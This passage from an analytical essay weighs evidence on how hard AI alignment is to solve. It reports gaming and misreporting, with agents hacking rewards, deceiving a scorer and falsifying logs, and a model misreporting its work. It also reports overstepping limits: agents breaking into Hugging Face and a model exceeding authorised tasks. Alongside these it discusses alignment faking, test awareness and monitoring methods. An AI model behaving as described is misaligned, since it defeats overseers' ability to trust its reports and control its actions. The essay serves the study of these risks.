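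A good result can even slightly lower the chance that the problem is cheap to solve. If models recognise tests 90 percent of the time when the problem is expensive or unsolvable, but only 50 percent of the time when it is cheap, that chance falls from 40 to 39 percent.

*Alignment is not solved* reports that Anthropic's researchers looked inside their models to estimate how much awareness of being tested changed the models' behaviour. For Claude Opus 4.5, they removed a set of training data that caused much of this awareness. The finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. Leike concludes that test awareness played a minor part in the improvement, though he cannot speak for other companies' models. If the chance that recognising the test explains a good result is 20 percent instead of 90, the updated probabilities are 55, 34 and 12 percent, so the result keeps most of its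 value as evidence.

That may not last, because Hubinger saw signs in 2025 that models were getting better at telling when they were being tested. He suggests testing them on records of real work inside AI companies, which are harder to distinguish from live work. But he expects models to recognise even those eventually, because the records describe the past.

### Why some researchers have become more optimistic

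In January 2026 Dalrymple, the researcher behind the plan for a formal model of the world, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. Transformer reports that the new figure assumes no further progress on alignment. He found current models better aligned than he had expected, and he is hopeful about using trusted weaker models to monitor stronger ones.

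His estimate implies that anyone willing to accept a risk of extinction between 1 in 20 and 1 in 12 would need to spend nothing more on research. Someone who wants the risk below 1 in 1,000 could agree with him about the evidence and still expect the remaining research to cost a lot.

Garriga-Alonso gives the most detailed case for a cheap problem in *Alignment will happen by default*. He argues that models learn what is good and bad from human writing, and that a little further training is enough to make them act on it. He bases this on several results:

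- In a test with a simulated trading firm, a model under pressure made an illegal trade and then hid it. When researchers gave it instructions that strongly discouraged this, the rate fell to nearly zero.
- Researchers trained a model against a lie detector that read its internal activity, and its rate of lying fell from 25 to 5 percent. They did not have to update the detector during training, although the model might have learned to fool it.
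- Models cheat less than he would have expected from the way companies train them. When asked, they admit that they cheated and that it was wrong.
- Nobody had seen a model plan a takeover in its written reasoning, although models were not yet good at hiding their plans there.

Garriga-Alonso's readers disputed his description of models as honest. One cited Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.5 cheated on 35 percent of impossible programming tasks, even when told to report if a task was impossible. Another had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document. It invented some, then invented more when he insisted on real ones. Other readers called this an ordinary error, but he thought the inventions were suspiciously close to what he wanted to hear. Garriga-Alonso said the example had changed his mind a little.

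Leike's change of mind is better evidence, because he had expected the opposite. Early in 2025, companies were greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for achieving a result. The first models trained this way lied and cheated so much that he wrote a worried memo to his colleagues. The increase continued, but simple fixes kept working, and he writes that the memo "didn't age well". In the table's terms, fixes carried over and at least one known failure, blackmail, stayed rare.

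These reasons concern the science, not how carefully companies apply it. They support the view that the problem is cheap to solve for models that people can still check. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is more cautious about the same trend. It argues that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement is too small to match the greater harm they could do.

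### Why present successes may prove little

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger considered most language models of late 2025 pretty well aligned. But he argued that researchers had not yet encountered the conditions that would make alignment hard, so their successes could not rule out a task the size of the Apollo program.

In early 2024 he had listed three ways in which models might acquire bad goals, each with a probability of causing a catastrophe.

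| Source of bad goals | Probability in early 2024 | His view in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict human text | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Training that brings out a bad character | 10–15% | Seen so far only in an easy form |
| Heavy training on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and hardly seen yet |

His second concern is that a language model can imitate many characters, and training may favour different ones as models get stronger. A weak model imitates a superintelligence poorly, so training that rewards success will favour more human characters, whose misbehaviour, such as blackmail, is crude. A stronger model can imitate a superintelligence well, so training may then favour that character. If it is hostile, it will probably be much better at hiding its hostility.

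The third concern is that training models on long tasks could produce one that only pretends to be aligned. Companies have good commercial reasons to train models on long tasks, such as running a business. A model does better at these tasks if it gathers money and influence and avoids being shut down. With enough of this training, it may stop imitating characters and become an agent with stable goals of its own. Most such agents would want to keep their goals, so they would pretend to be aligned until training was over. Once they could pretend successfully, rewarding good results would no longer correct their goals.

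Only the smallest of these risks has clearly shrunk. If we take the middle of each range and treat the risks as independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe was 37 percent in 2024. Lowering the first risk to 3 percent and leaving the others alone reduces the total only to 34 percent.

Today's models would probably behave well even if the problem were expensive. They could do so without recognising any tests, as long as they were weak enough for people to find their faults. If the likelihoods of good behaviour under the three hypotheses are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, observing it moves the hypotheses' starting probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 percent only to 44, 39 and 17 percent.

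This is a testable scientific claim. If companies train models heavily on year-long business tasks and auditors still find no hidden goals, the third concern becomes much less likely. Hubinger can't attribute every success to the easy stage, because he names the training that should cause trouble, and he thinks researchers can already begin to study it in deliberately misaligned models. He was no less worried in September 2026, when he put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That is fairly close to Dalrymple's 5–8 percent, although their estimates may cover different periods.

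### What went wrong at OpenAI in 2026

The July break-in at Hugging Face began with a security test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to turn known software weaknesses into working attacks. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to score. They found they could leave messages for one another in a system meant for downloading software. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93 percent were among the unsolved 198.

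*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had done so. These findings are somewhat uncertain because the investigators had to use AI agents that they call "often-unreliable" to read more than a thousand very long records.

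Much of the failure came from not making proper use of existing safeguards. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack peaked, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about related activity, but the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. In later experiments, adding the instructions and software from those products cut the agents' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold, and an AI reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary, agrees that reasonable monitoring would have caught the attack, but questions OpenAI's description of this as reducing misalignment. Monitoring can stop an agent's attack without changing its tendency to attempt one.

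The agents' willingness to attack at all is a scientific problem, and their training had made it worse. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing it. The agent exploited a weakness to read and copy the hidden original, and was rewarded. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating and the probing of systems outside the task both became more common as training went on. It says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen, but new ones slip through as models and training tasks become more complex. This is a known failure returning in a new form, as the expensive case predicts. Opus 4.5 had also cheated on impossible tasks, but without breaking into another company.

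The incident does not fit Hubinger's most serious concern well. The agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they had long-term goals. In their reasoning, they also wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, so people could have read their plans if they had looked.

Their safety training also had some effect. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) notes that the agents broke into computers but did not try to manipulate people, a limit they had learned. He takes this as an example of how unevenly such training carries over to new situations. He calls GPT-6 Astra, released in September, significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

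The improvement did not carry over to the next version. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was also better at finishing difficult work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to train an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its limits. The same persistence had contributed to the attack on Hugging Face.

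The regression concerns the science, because OpenAI did not know the cause when it shelved the model. The decision to shelve it concerns application, and there the company's process worked. Its tests found the fault, and it gave up a release. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says OpenAI will look for the cause, keep the same underlying model and use more reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. If that works within a few months and the fault does not return in later models, the episode will look like a minor setback in a cheap problem.

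OpenAI had already recovered from one failure in this way. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff using a model built for long tasks saw new kinds of misbehaviour that existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from what it had learned, improved training and monitoring, and restored limited access.

Pachocki is more worried about a slower trend. OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' written reasoning, and its evaluations indicate that this is becoming less dependable. Models now mix private reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, they are better at controlling what they write in their reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. If the problem is expensive, we would expect detection methods to weaken like this as models improve. Pachocki has little reason to exaggerate the decline,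 since he calls this monitoring OpenAI's main bet. He hopes to combine it with tools that read a model's internal activity.

The year's evidence makes a cheap solution less likely than it looked in January, but probably not by much. OpenAI found and dealt with the failures behind two of the three setbacks before a public release, and ordinary precautions would probably have prevented most of the damage in the third. The evidence does little to show whether the problem is expensive to solve or unsolvable.

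### Which methods has the evidence tested?

Olah's scale compares AI safety with other projects, which makes it hard to check against experiments. Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* instead ranks difficulty by the method that would be enough to align AI powerful enough to transform the world. The right-hand column below matches recent results to these levels.

| Level | What would be enough | Results from 2025 and 2026 |
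|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training | Blackmail by early 2025 models counts against it |
| 2 | Human feedback in many situations | Works for most behaviour of current models |
| 3 | AI feedback based on written principles | Blackmail nearly vanished, but GPT-6.1 Astra got worse |
| 4 | Ways to supervise work that people cannot judge unaided | Little progress on fuzzy tasks |
| 5 | The same, with AI systems improving the supervision | Agents do well mainly where a task has a score |
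| 6 | Supervision that also reads the model's internal activity | Promising lie detectors and checks for test awareness |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems that evade all of these | Only weaker stand-ins, such as models trained to misbehave |
| 8 | Theory that predicts faults in advance | Pachocki sees no satisfactory theory |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning, the basis of today's AI | None |
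| 10 | Nothing | None |

Martin draws a line after level 3, beyond which he assumes a capable system can earn perfect approval by learning what its examiners want to see. Good behaviour then no longer shows that the system has the right goals. He draws another line after level 7, where a system suddenly becomes able to escape all earlier methods and nobody can safely experiment on it.

Most of the encouraging results come from methods at levels 2 and 3. If the problem is at level 6, those methods would still make today's models look aligned, because these models are not yet good enough at deceiving evaluators. The early results on lie detectors and checks for test awareness deserve more attention than another good score on a behavioural test, because these are the methods that would matter if good behaviour stopped being evidence of alignment.

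The levels don't convert into dollars. Martin gives only their order, and he thinks the steps from 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8 are especially large. He ranks reading a model's internal activity above scalable oversight but accepts that it might be easier. The level that developers need may also rise. He placed GPT-4 between levels 2 and 3 and thought a slightly stronger model might require level 5, so a developer who has just caught up may fall behind with the next release.

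### Studies that would separate the cases

Funders could test whether progress rises with spending by giving large increases to randomly chosen subfields. They might take 20 subfields, pair them by size, and toss a coin to decide which of each pair gets twice its usual budget for three years. A panel that did not know which subfields had received the extra money would then judge the progress in all 20. Based on 2025 spending estimates, doubling the budgets of half the field would cost an extra $135 million to $225 million a year. Without the coin toss, funders would choose the subfields that already looked promising, and nobody could tell whether the money had made the difference.

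With only twenty subfields, by a rough calculation, the extra money would have to raise progress by about nine tenths of the normal variation between subfields before the panel could distinguish its effect from luck. Researchers might also leave the losing subfields for the winning ones, which would exaggerate the benefit. A discovery in one subfield might help the others, which would hide the benefit.

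The study would also be almost useless for detecting rare ideas. If each subfield has a 3 percent chance of a breakthrough each year and double funding raises this to 6 percent, the ten winners would average about 1.8 breakthroughs over three years and the ten losers about 0.9. A difference that small could easily arise by chance. The panel could also judge only progress on current problems, which might not be progress towards a safe superintelligence.

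Advance predictions would be much cheaper. Before a company trains its next model, researchers inside and outside the company would state the probability that each existing fix will still work on it. Other researchers would then write new tests. Hubinger wants the field to become good at this kind of prediction because developers will eventually have to trust a training method without being able to check its results. Pachocki writes that the results of large training runs sometimes surprise the people who run them.

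The Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened, would show whether the forecasters knew anything useful. Lower scores are better. Suppose 16 of 20 fixes survive. A forecaster who gives every fix an 80 percent chance of surviving scores 0.16. One who gives 95 percent to each fix that survives and 20 percent to each that fails scores 0.01. If forecasters regularly did that well, researchers would understand why their fixes work, which is more reassuring than a high survival rate that nobody can explain.

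Companies would have to record which fixes they kept using. Otherwise, a fault that returned because somebody dropped a fix would look like a scientific failure. They would also have to keep the new tests out of training. Even if every forecast over five small steps were correct, people might still be unable to predict the step at which they stop understanding what a model does. Repeated failures would leave open whether better methods exist.

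Blind audits would show whether hidden faults are getting harder to find. For each new generation of models, one team would prepare 40 versions of a model and plant a different fault in each of 20. Auditors would get the same number of hours each time and would not know how many versions were faulty. The organisers would count false alarms as well as faults found, because auditors could catch every fault by calling every version faulty.

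If auditors found 18 of the 20 faults in one generation and 16 in the next, the drop could easily be chance. A drop from 18 to 12 would be hard to dismiss as chance. After such a drop, the organisers could give auditors better tools and see whether detection recovered, as it should if the problem is expensive but solvable. The faults to plant first are the ones Hubinger fears most, which come from heavy training on long tasks.

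A planted fault may still differ from a natural one. Researchers plant faults they can imagine and confirm, but the most dangerous fault may be one nobody has thought of. A capable model might also recognise the audit or tamper with the evidence. During the July incident, agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7 percent of the records they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. Auditors would need to settle such disagreements before relying on a model's records. Even finding every fault would not show that anyone can fix them.
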